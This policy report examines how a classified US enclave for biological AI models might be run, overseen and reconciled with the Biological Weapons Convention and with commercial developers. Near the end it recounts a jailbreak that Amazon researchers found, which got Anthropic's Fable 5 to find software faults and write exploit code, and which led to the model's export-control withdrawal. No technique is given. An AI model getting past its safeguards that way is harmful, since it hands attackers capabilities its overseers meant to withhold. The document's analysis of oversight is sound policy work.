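The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that efforts to protect sensitive science must not unduly slow innovation. The government has no reliable figures on the cost of classification, so it is hard to know how much slowing to expect. The National Academies nevertheless recommend weighing the benefits and drawbacks before moving a higher-risk algorithm into a restricted or classified environment.

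One drawback of secrecy is that fewer people look for mistakes. According to the National Academies, the NIH broadened its data-sharing rules in 2007 largely because leading journals had published fraudulent work that other scientists could not reproduce. In 2003 it had required a plan for sharing data only from scientists who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs. The 2007 change removed that threshold for large studies of human genetic variation.

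Secret research can be peer reviewed, but only by people with clearances. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, three reviewers would catch it about 66% of the time, and twenty readers would almost always catch it. Reviewers from one laboratory would probably do worse, because colleagues tend to share assumptions.

Errors can also spread from an enclave to open science. The National Academies warn that bad data can multiply when an AI model produces faulty results, someone adds them to a dataset, and another model learns from them. Scientists can stop this if they can trace each result to its source. If an enclave released a prediction but kept its sources secret, outside scientists could not trace any errors in it.

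Secrecy also leads people to repeat work. If the countermeasures laboratory kept a drug's failure secret, a university might spend years testing the same drug. Another government laboratory might too, because cleared scientists see only the secrets that their own work requires.

Secrecy does the most harm when it keeps a warning from someone who could act on it. Suppose the laboratory learns that a stockpiled drug would fail against a likely threat. The order lets agencies share classified information with state and local health departments, but normally only with staff who have clearances, and few hospital pharmacists have them. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head can tell people without clearances, but must limit how many are told and what they learn. A pharmacist might therefore not hear about the problem until an outbreak had begun and it was too late to order a different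 drug.

A secret laboratory could also make foreign governments suspect a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, even if all its work was defensive, because it can be difficult to tell defensive biological research from work on a weapon. The National Academies think countries will probably need to be as open as possible about their data and algorithms to trust each other.

### Ways to reduce the cost

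Officials must already set a time limit when they classify something. The default is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. Exceptions include the identities of human spies and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is much longer than most AI models remain useful. The laboratory could ask for the secrecy to end when a replacement for the failed drug reaches the stockpile, instead of on a fixed date.

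A time limit on secrecy helps only if someone then releases the information. The Knight First Amendment Institute complains that releases of historical records can stall for decades while agencies refer files to one another. A model trained on data from five agencies could face the same delay. The institute wants Congress to make each agency spend as much on declassification as 10% of its classification costs.

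Unclassified summaries are quicker, because officials can write one on the day they classify a report. A summary for hospitals could leave out the test results and recommend that they stock a second drug. Even this could reveal something, since an adversary might ask why hospitals suddenly wanted the drug. The government could hide the reason by recommending several changes at once, or it could buy the drug itself.

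Cleared outside reviewers can find errors that a summary would leave out and question whether information should be secret at all. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge classifications they think are wrong, forbids retaliation against them, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. Members of the public can also request a review, but they must describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is difficult if they don't know it exists. A few university biologists with clearances could make these challenges on behalf of scientists without access. The Knight First Amendment Institute also suggests cash awards for government staff whose challenges succeed.

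None of these remedies requires anyone to warn a hospital. A senior official may release a secret if the public interest outweighs the expected damage, but doesn't have to. A stronger rule would require the enclave's director to act within, say, 30 days of learning that a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test in current use might fail. The director would either send health agencies a warning they could use or give an outside reviewer with a security clearance written reasons for not doing so.

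A duty to share would help patients more than the other three remedies, but it is also the riskiest, because an attacker could learn from a warning about a failed drug which threat the country cannot treat. The decision to issue a warning should depend largely on whether hospitals have an alternative. If they can switch to another drug, an early warning protects patients and the weakness soon disappears. If no other drug exists, the government has a better case for staying silent while scientists look for one, but it should review that decision every few months.

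## Who would run and oversee it?

No US law names an operator for a biological AI enclave, and no agency has everything needed to run one. The Energy Department has the strongest computers, the Defense Department has long experience in biodefence, and the intelligence agencies know most about foreign threats. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, specialises in evaluating models but has little money. A public-private institute could combine these strengths, but nobody has created one.

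The choice of operator also affects whether other countries believe the work is defensive. If a health institute and a spy agency trained the same model on the same data, foreign governments would be much more suspicious of the spy agency.

### Five possible operators

| Operator | Main mission | Computing | Biological expertise | Power to classify | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
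| Energy Department laboratories | Science and nuclear weapons | Very strong, including a classified supercomputer | Strong | Up to Top Secret | The department promotes AI for science |
| Defense Department | Military readiness | Classified networks, mostly for running finished models | Strong in biodefence | Up to Top Secret | It would use what the enclave produced |
| An intelligence agency | Learning about foreign threats | Classified, with few public details | Limited | Up to Top Secret | It would be testing its own warnings |
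| CAISI | Evaluating AI models | Limited by its budget | Borrowed from other agencies | Up to Secret, through the commerce secretary | Its department also promotes American industry |
| National Institute for Bioresilience (proposed) | Biodefence and recovery from outbreaks | Its own, if Congress pays | Shared by government and companies | None unless the government grants it | Its private partners could profit from its decisions |

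The limits on classification come from an order that President Obama issued in 2009 alongside the main classification rules. CAISI could still take part in Top Secret tests, but another department would have to classify the results.

The Energy Department is probably the best choice to run the machines. Its laboratories already employ biologists, protect secrets and give outside scientists time on their computers. However, the department also leads the Genesis Mission, the presidential programme to speed up research with AI, so its managers would have a reason to approve projects quickly. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It split the commission up in 1974 because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. The Energy Department could likewise run an enclave while a different agency decided which projects to allow.

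According to Sherwood Randall, the Defense Department's chemical and biological defence programme is already setting up a related project called the Digital Biosecurity Forge, an early version of a national store of biological data and models. The department could quickly turn an enclave's predictions into vaccines for troops. But an enclave that answered to military commanders might neglect civilian needs, and foreign governments would find it harder to accept that it was purely defensive.

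An intelligence agency has the strongest claim to run the enclave when a project begins with a spy's report. No American proposal since 2024 would have such an agency run the site alone, although the National Academies would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence help lead their proposed BioCATALYST network. Intelligence officers could supply questions to an enclave without running it, and outside biologists could then judge whether the agency's warnings made scientific sense.

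CAISI would be better suited to testing the models than to hosting them. Sherwood Randall recommends that CAISI or a similar federal body set standards for testing advanced AI models, and that a separate new office oversee biological data. CAISI's funding of $10 million a year is less than a third of her estimate of the cost of training Evo 2.

### The proposed bioresilience institute

The National Institute for Bioresilience is the most detailed of the public-private proposals. Sherwood Randall wants Congress to charter it, and she divides its work into three tiers.

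In the broadest tier, universities and start-ups would get access to data, models and computing for research that needs no special biosafety controls. The middle tier would cover dangerous pathogens, harmful biological designs and tests of what advanced AI models can do. Only government laboratories and private partners with suitable clearances and experience could use it, and sensitive data would stay in secure enclaves. In the top tier, Bio Emergency Services Teams would go to outbreaks, much as Energy Department teams go to nuclear incidents.

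A standing Dual-Use Biological Review Board would oversee the sensitive data and the tests of AI models, and applicants could appeal its decisions. Sherwood Randall does not say who would appoint the members, how many would come from companies, or who would hear the appeals. She also leaves open whether one federal agency should run the tests or experts from several agencies should work together at one site. These details matter because if companies supplied half the members, for example, they might be judging research that could lead to their own products.

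She also acknowledges that Congress would have to write a charter, provide long-term funding and decide how privacy law applies to a central biological database. It might need to write new intellectual property rules for models that the partners produce together. She cites a precedent for the funding in SEMATECH, a semiconductor research consortium that received $100 million a year from the Defense Department for five years. Without a statute, a new president could close an institute that a predecessor had set up.

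The middle tier also conflicts with current policy, because Sherwood Randall includes "gain-of-function research" in it, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. A month before her report came out, the White House banned federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind. A federally funded institute could still do safer work, but it would need to define that part of its mission more narrowly.

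### The July 2026 research policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society. If research might meet that description, an independent review board must advise that it does not before the research can receive federal funding. The policy covers the government's own laboratories, including contractor-run ones such as Los Alamos and Livermore.

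The policy exempts purely computational research, so an American laboratory can use a model to design a new biological agent, provided the work involves no country, institution or person that the government considers a security threat. The ordinary rules apply once scientists propose to make the agent. If the hypothetical countermeasures laboratory's model suggested altering a virus, the scientists could store and study the suggestion, but they would have to go through the review before they started making the virus.

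This limit is reasonable for most research, because many designs made on a computer never work and a review board could not read them all. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes information hazards, and a design can be one before anyone makes what it describes. The policy's only specific response is to have the White House science office convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology, and that group has no stated power to stop a project.

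The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review board. The board must include experts in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity and national security. The policy does not require experts in AI or computational biology, although the board may add others. It also does not require members to hold security clearances, so the board might be unable to read a classified proposal.

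The board's independence is uncertain too. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes a "public-facing" board that will judge research impartially. But the agencies that fund research will set up the board, and some of its members will be officials. The board must publish an annual account of its recommendations, leaving out anything that could compromise national security. If most of an enclave's projects fell under that exception, outsiders would learn very little from it.

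The policy relies heavily on scientists to recognise dangerous work. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal might be prohibited. The board may check up to 25% of the "no" answers, so a wrong one has at most a one in four chance of being checked. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which strongly deters lying but does little to prevent honest mistakes.

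The policy mostly doesn't cover private research. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report risky projects it funds from other sources, but the policy only encourages companies with no federal money to follow the rules. It says Congress would have to act to stop dangerous privately funded work.

### Five decisions for an overseer

An overseer needs to be able to approve a project, raise its risk level, stop it, release its results and find out about accidents. US rules cover most of this for laboratory experiments, but much less of it for models.

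| Decision | Who could make it today | What no federal rule appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a project | The funding agency, with the review board's advice on risky laboratory work | Biological risk review of purely computational work |
| Raise its risk level | The lead scientist and a local committee, or an official who can classify information | A model that proves more capable than expected |
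| Stop it | The lead scientist, the funding agency or the official responsible for the computer system | A duty to stop training because of a model's biological abilities |
| Release a result | The institution, or an official with power to declassify it | A safety standard for releasing unclassified weights |
| Report an accident | The lead scientist, or security staff if secrets escape | A duty to report a new capability of concern |

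Suppose the countermeasures laboratory wants to approve two projects, one to fine-tune a model on existing test results and another to alter a virus and measure what happens. The virus project would go to a local committee of at least five people with biological expertise, and then to the national review board if it might be too dangerous. The board should normally reply within 90 days, or 30 if officials say the work is critical to national security. The model project could start as soon as its funder and the computer's managers agreed, even if the finished model might be more hazardous than the altered virus.

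Raising the risk level is harder because the danger may emerge gradually. A laboratory scientist who sees an experiment becoming riskier must halt it and tell the funding agency. If a model unexpectedly did very well on a hazardous task, the laboratory could classify the results, provided they met the legal test for secrecy. Classification would limit who could see the results, but it would not settle whether training should continue. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels might fill part of this gap. An enclave should decide before training which test scores would trigger a review and who would conduct it.

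The funding agency can also stop a project by withdrawing its money, and the official who authorised the computer system can shut it down if its security fails. In *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, an account of a 2026 panel of national laboratory staff, Lee warns that the government's standard process for authorising computers was not designed for AI. An official may have all the right paperwork and still not understand how the model could fail. It would be safer to let either the security official or a biological safety officer suspend a job, and to require both to agree before it restarts.

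The enclave should require both a classification review and a biological hazard review before releasing a result. A classification officer can decide that a result contains no secrets, but may not know whether it would help someone cause an outbreak. A biologist might spot that hazard but have no legal power to withhold an unclassified result. The July policy bars institutions from releasing information that would compromise national security, but does not specify how to judge a model's weights.

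Under the clearest rule, a lead scientist whose research turns out to be of the prohibited kind must halt it immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An enclave could adopt the same deadline for reporting an unexpected capability. It would need to define "unexpected capability" carefully, because models often produce surprising results that turn out to be errors, and staff who had to report every one would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

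Local biosafety committees, which check that laboratory work is safe, are an obvious choice for some of these duties. The US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes strengthening them and extending NIH biosafety rules to all biohazards, with public comments due by 19 October. But these committees are used to judging protective clothing, ventilation and waste. To supervise an enclave, a committee would also need someone who understands how models learn and someone cleared to read the classified files.

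### Watching the overseer

Congress controls an enclave's budget and can summon the officials in charge, but which committees oversaw it would depend on who ran it. The armed services committees oversee the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The House science committee oversees much of the Energy Department's research, as well as CAISI's parent agency, and the two intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. If all of these agencies contributed staff and money to a site, each committee could assume that another was overseeing it.

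Secrecy limits how many people in Congress can help oversee a project. For some special access programmes, the defence secretary may tell only the chair and the senior minority-party member of each defence committee. They are unlikely to be biologists and may not be allowed to ask one for advice. Congress could require that, for every classified biological AI project, at least one cleared scientist on a committee's staff can read the whole file.

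Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, can audit classified work to check whether staff followed the rules and whether the money went where it should. But an enclave should not depend on an inspector general alone. The defense secretary and the CIA director can block some audits on national security grounds, though they must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, and a judge later found that he had broken the law.

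The White House has few people to coordinate this work. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity at the White House at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 it was relying on a small group that included two CIA employees, an Air Force doctor, a part-time RAND researcher and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

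Bills announced in Congress in September 2026 would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protect genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agency could help keep thieves out of an enclave, but it would not be well placed to decide whether a project inside was too dangerous to run.

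### Who owns a jointly trained model?

Suppose three laboratories each contribute secret test results to one model, a fourth organisation supplies the computers, and the Defense Department pays for the work. Panellists at the national laboratories' 2026 meeting had no settled answer on who would own the model, according to Lee, who works for a government technology contractor. They also asked who would be liable for it, who could use it and what would happen if the partnership changed.

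Owning the model could mean several things. The Defense Department might have a contractual right to use it, while the laboratories kept rights in their data and the computer operator kept the only working copy. Officials at each laboratory might also have a say in whether the model stayed secret. If five officials had to approve a release and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be 59%.

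The laboratories could also disagree about what is secret. Lee says that classification guidance is often incomplete and differs between laboratories, which have no shared vocabulary for labelling their data. One laboratory might label results Secret while another treats very similar results as unclassified. The joint model would usually have to follow the stricter label, so staff at the second laboratory could lose access to it even though their own data helped train it.

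The partners should sign an agreement before training starts, because a finished model is difficult to divide. They could name one agency to control the weights, give every contributor a right to use them, and set a deadline for deciding on releases. They should also agree on whether the remaining partners must retrain the model if a laboratory leaves and withdraws its data.

The partners could store what the model learns from each laboratory's data in a separate small file, which would let them remove one file and keep the others. This would make ownership much simpler, but the model might miss useful patterns that appear only when it trains on all the data together.

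### What the Biological Weapons Convention permits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned biological weapons since it came into force in 1975. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

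The treaty therefore permits some work with dangerous organisms, depending partly on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a small sample of a virus to test a vaccine, but a country could not justify keeping tonnes of it for that purpose. This approach lets the treaty cover organisms that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. Members have repeatedly agreed that the treaty applies to new science and technology.

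The treaty is harder to apply to an AI model. Article I does not mention data or software, and a model is not itself a biological agent. If a government used a model to design an agent for a weapon, that would arguably be a banned step in developing the weapon. If it used the same model to find out which vaccines might fail, its purpose would be protective. The test of quantity helps very little, because one copy of a model is enough for either purpose.

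Outsiders have trouble telling defensive research from offensive research. Defenders sometimes need to study how an attack might work before they can prepare for it, so they may ask the same questions as an attacker. They differ in what they plan to do with the answers, which satellite images cannot show. Satellites could photograph the tanks, storage and test ranges that an old-fashioned weapons factory needed, but a classified data centre that trains biological models looks much like one that trains models to read maps.

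The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could settle the matter. Countries negotiated it during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme. In the 1990s, members negotiated an agreement to add declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets.

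The treaty banning biological weapons binds 189 countries but still has no independent body to verify that they comply (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members can consult each other about suspicions or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 with accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, three countries voted against it, and ten abstained.

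### The projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001, less than two months after the United States rejected the draft agreement, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. Officials said all three were defensive.

In Clear Vision, the CIA had a contractor build a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb and test it without live germs, to learn how well the original would have worked. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether a terrorist could do the same without attracting attention. The factory produced only harmless bacteria. In Jefferson, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine would still protect people.

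The US government maintained that the projects complied with the treaty because their purpose was defensive. Its defenders could add that the quantities were small and that the government had good reasons to worry about Russian research and terrorism. They could also argue that Article I bans weapons designed for hostile use, while the CIA had designed its copy of the bomb for testing. Officials said it lacked a fuse and other working parts.

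Critics thought this reading made the treaty too easy to evade. Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its part about germs but not in its part about weapons, so in their view copying a germ bomb is illegal whatever the reason. They also asked how Washington would have reacted if Iran had secretly copied a germ bomb and called the work defensive.

Bacchus is the easiest of the three to defend, since it used harmless bacteria. Jefferson seems defensible if the scientists made no more than they needed and had no safer way to test the vaccine. Clear Vision is the most doubtful, because it involved a device that had no peaceful use in its original form. No court or international body ruled on any of them.

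The United States could have reduced the suspicion without publishing technical details by including these projects in the annual biodefence declarations that BWC members are supposed to submit. It left them out, which made even Bacchus look worse than it probably was. A modern enclave could repeat this mistake if its managers kept a project's existence secret when only the data needed protection.

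### Reassuring other countries

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, a striking change from the American position in 2001. He said the effort would use an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but did not explain how it would work. AI could compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite pictures and flag mismatches, but it could not determine from outside a sealed data centre what a model was for.

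Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. The group needs every member's agreement, and it had not agreed on a verification system by the end of 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the treaty "faces a defining test" as biology advances.

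The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has been holding discussions on scientific advice and practical tools for the Biological Weapons Convention (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). Khotcholava, also at UNIDIR, wants any new measures to cover the whole range of threats, including those that AI makes possible (2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*). By contrast, Lewis considers calls for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality" (2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*). If Lewis is right, the operator of an enclave will have to rely on measures that one country or a few allies can take by themselves.

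The easiest way to reassure other governments is to declare the enclave every year under the Biological Weapons Convention. The operator could state its location, purpose, budget and overseers, and broadly describe its work. Sherwood Randall wants her institute's rules to become a model for other members' laws and the basis for American declarations, and hopes this would press China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to be equally open. That seems optimistic, since only a little over half of members submit declarations and nobody checks them. Still, a declaration gives other governments something to compare with their own intelligence, and if they later discover a project, it looks much less suspicious if the government has already mentioned it.

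The operator could also publish a list of forbidden projects. The July policy already does something like this for federally funded experiments. A list for the enclave might forbid staff from training a model to make a disease more harmful, or from designing ways to deliver an agent. It should use broad terms so that it does not guide an attacker. Other governments could not check that staff obeyed the list, but staff would know when a manager asked for something forbidden and could report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

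Allied observers would provide better evidence, because they could read the logs and question the scientists. France and Germany have held similar peer reviews, inviting foreign experts to tour laboratories and discuss the host country's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A classified enclave could admit a few cleared experts from close allies. Their approval would reassure other allies more than it would China or Russia, which might assume that American partners would protect American secrets. Observers from a neutral country would be more convincing, but the operator could show them only the rules, the building and unclassified projects.

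The most useful physical safeguard is to separate the people who design with models from the people who confirm designs in a laboratory. The enclave would have no biological laboratory, and its staff could not order experiments elsewhere on their own. They would have to send each request to a second institution, where a committee with different managers would check its purpose and whether a harmless substitute would do. The operator could then show observers that nobody at the enclave could make an organism. This also fits the July policy, whose main controls apply when scientists propose to make or alter something.

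Sherwood Randall prefers to keep testing close to high-containment laboratories and classified intelligence, because she thinks the results would not be credible otherwise. Her concern is reasonable, because a computer prediction is weak evidence of what a design would do. But experimental evidence can come from another site, and the delay would matter little for most projects. In an emergency, the second institution could review a request in a day or two, and the operator could declare the experiment afterwards.

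## How would it work alongside commercial developers?

Companies build the most capable general-purpose models, so a government that wanted one in a biological enclave would have to get it from a company. In return, companies would want information about real threats, which they cannot collect themselves and often are not allowed to read. Governments and companies already cooperate in several ways, but none of these is a classified enclave for biology.

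The US government has no clear legal power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but in June 2026 it used export law in an unprecedented way to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Four existing arrangements

| Arrangement | What the company supplies | What the government supplies | Is the setting classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at national laboratories | Models for government scientists to use | Computers, data and questions | Yes, on Venado at Los Alamos |
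| GPT-Rosalind | Use of a restricted life-sciences model | Questions and problems to work on | Not described as classified |
| Voluntary testing by CAISI | Models before release, often with safeguards removed | Test results | It can be |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Credits, access to models and technical help | £100 million and links to public health agencies | Not described as classified |

OpenAI's deployments at the nuclear weapons laboratories are the closest existing arrangement to a classified enclave. Its models run on Venado, the classified supercomputer that the laboratories share. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) lists deployments at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, though it is unclear whether Lawrence Livermore and Sandia run their own copies. The model has to be installed on the classified network because the data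 cannot leave it. The scientists' questions stay there too, so OpenAI learns how its model performed only if the laboratory tells an OpenAI employee with a clearance.

OpenAI provides GPT-Rosalind through managed access, which means it controls the model and decides who may use it. Selected US agencies and allied partners can use it to plan for outbreaks, build early-warning systems and develop diagnostics and countermeasures. Under a parallel programme, Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI sponsors access for vetted outside developers who are building tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks and modelling their spread. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to connect GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens altered enzymes for use in treatments and in studying biological threats.

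In voluntary testing, a company gives CAISI access to an unreleased model and receives the results. The company can refuse to take part, and CAISI cannot make it act on the findings. Anthropic has offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a large allocation of computing power. The computing power would be useful to CAISI, which has little money, but testers should not have to depend on a company for the computing they need to test its models.

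Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government is still setting up, will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. According to an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will contribute models and expertise.

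Up to two-thirds of the £300 million will therefore come as credits and help rather than cash. Credits can't pay for a virologist or a freezer, and the lab can spend them only with the company that gave them. The lab might also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed a company supplying a third of its resources. Its first tasks reduce this conflict because they involve detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments, not judging the companies' models.

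### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump postponed an order on reviewing AI models hours before he was due to sign it. About a week later, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense. Buntz pointed out that the postponement left the company to set its own terms for giving the government early access in biology.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together,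 so that organisations such as banks and hospitals can strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar tool.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models, and it provides no penalty for developers that don't take part.

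The agencies had 60 days to design the process, and the White House said they finished on time. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A company outside the process therefore can't tell whether its next model would qualify.

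### What would biology need?

The White House does not appear to have extended this review to biology. The order authorises a benchmark only for cyber capabilities, and no later public document adds a biological one. Officials may discuss biology with companies privately, but the order gives them no process for it.

Extending the order to biological models would take more than adding the word "biological." The NSA employs experts in codes and computer attacks, so another agency would have to decide which models were dangerous, probably the Energy Department or the health department with help from CAISI. The government would also need accredited computers for the secret parts of the tests and biologists with clearances to grade the answers.

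Thirty days would be too short for much of the biological testing. In cybersecurity, examiners can let a model attack a simulated network and see the same day whether it gets in. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that detecting a similar jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. The randomised trial of novices took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Unless developers shared their models earlier in training, a 30-day biological review would have to rely on computer tests and expert judgement.

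Early access would also achieve less in biology than in cybersecurity. A bank that gets a cyber model a month early can fix faults in its software before criminals exploit them, but a health agency can't develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. The main benefit of choosing trusted partners would be keeping the riskiest abilities with vetted scientists for much longer, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the procedures that drug companies already use for dangerous materials. That would work well for those companies but do little for a university or a small public health laboratory.

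A White House national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies on threat intelligence, joint red teaming, staff vetting and data-centre security. An enclave would need all four. But in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) criticises the memorandum for concentrating on cyber threats and treating the partnerships as one-off arrangements.

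An executive order of 29 September mostly changes vocabulary, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no duties on companies. The order does require officials to propose a new legal definition by late November. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some AI laws might not cover specialised biological models.

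In the accord they signed with Trump the same day, six technology companies agreed to monitor their models for biosecurity risks, among others, during training and use, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm, which *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes as an advance on the voluntary pledges of 2023. The accord gives the government no test of its own and no right to see a model. The government therefore has only the companies' promises to monitor themselves in biology, while in cyber it has a benchmark but no power to make anyone take it.

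### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the June order, the administration showed that it had other ways to stop a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

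The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

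Both grounds are open to challenge. For years the department had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the software itself was not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

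The two sides give different accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials described their evidence only verbally. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software faults and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same faults, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

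Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports an account by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the export control after Amodei refused. Anthropic's two statements do not mention this request. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another reason for the control, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.

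Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards might still be too weak for a very capable model. But outsiders can't check either statement, because no assessment has been published.

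Kessler also said that other departments did not review the letter, because the law requires their review only for licence applications. Switching off a product with a huge number of users therefore required less review than licensing a single export.

On 26 June the department let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. In its letter, the department found "appropriate safeguards" in place, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting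 and addressing security risks.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, so part of the settlement's burden fell on ordinary users.

### Was the concern about biology?

The public evidence points clearly to a cybersecurity problem. Anthropic, Sacks and the lawyers who studied the letter all describe it that way, and the trusted partners who regained access to Mythos 5 defend computer systems and infrastructure.

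The website Tech Jacks Solutions claims that the department acted on "biosecurity and national security grounds". It does not quote the government, and it links the dispute to a defence procurement law rather than the export laws that Mayer Brown found in the letter. The same page discusses a campaign for DNA screening that Anthropic had joined, which may explain the confusion. Since the letter gave no detailed reasons, officials could have had an undisclosed biological concern, but neither side's public account mentions one.

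Biology could easily cause the next dispute, however. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for helping someone create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for any earlier model. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If someone found a way around that safeguard, officials and the company would have to judge how much harm could result, and some of the relevant evidence might be secret.

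### The proposal for a threat fusion centre

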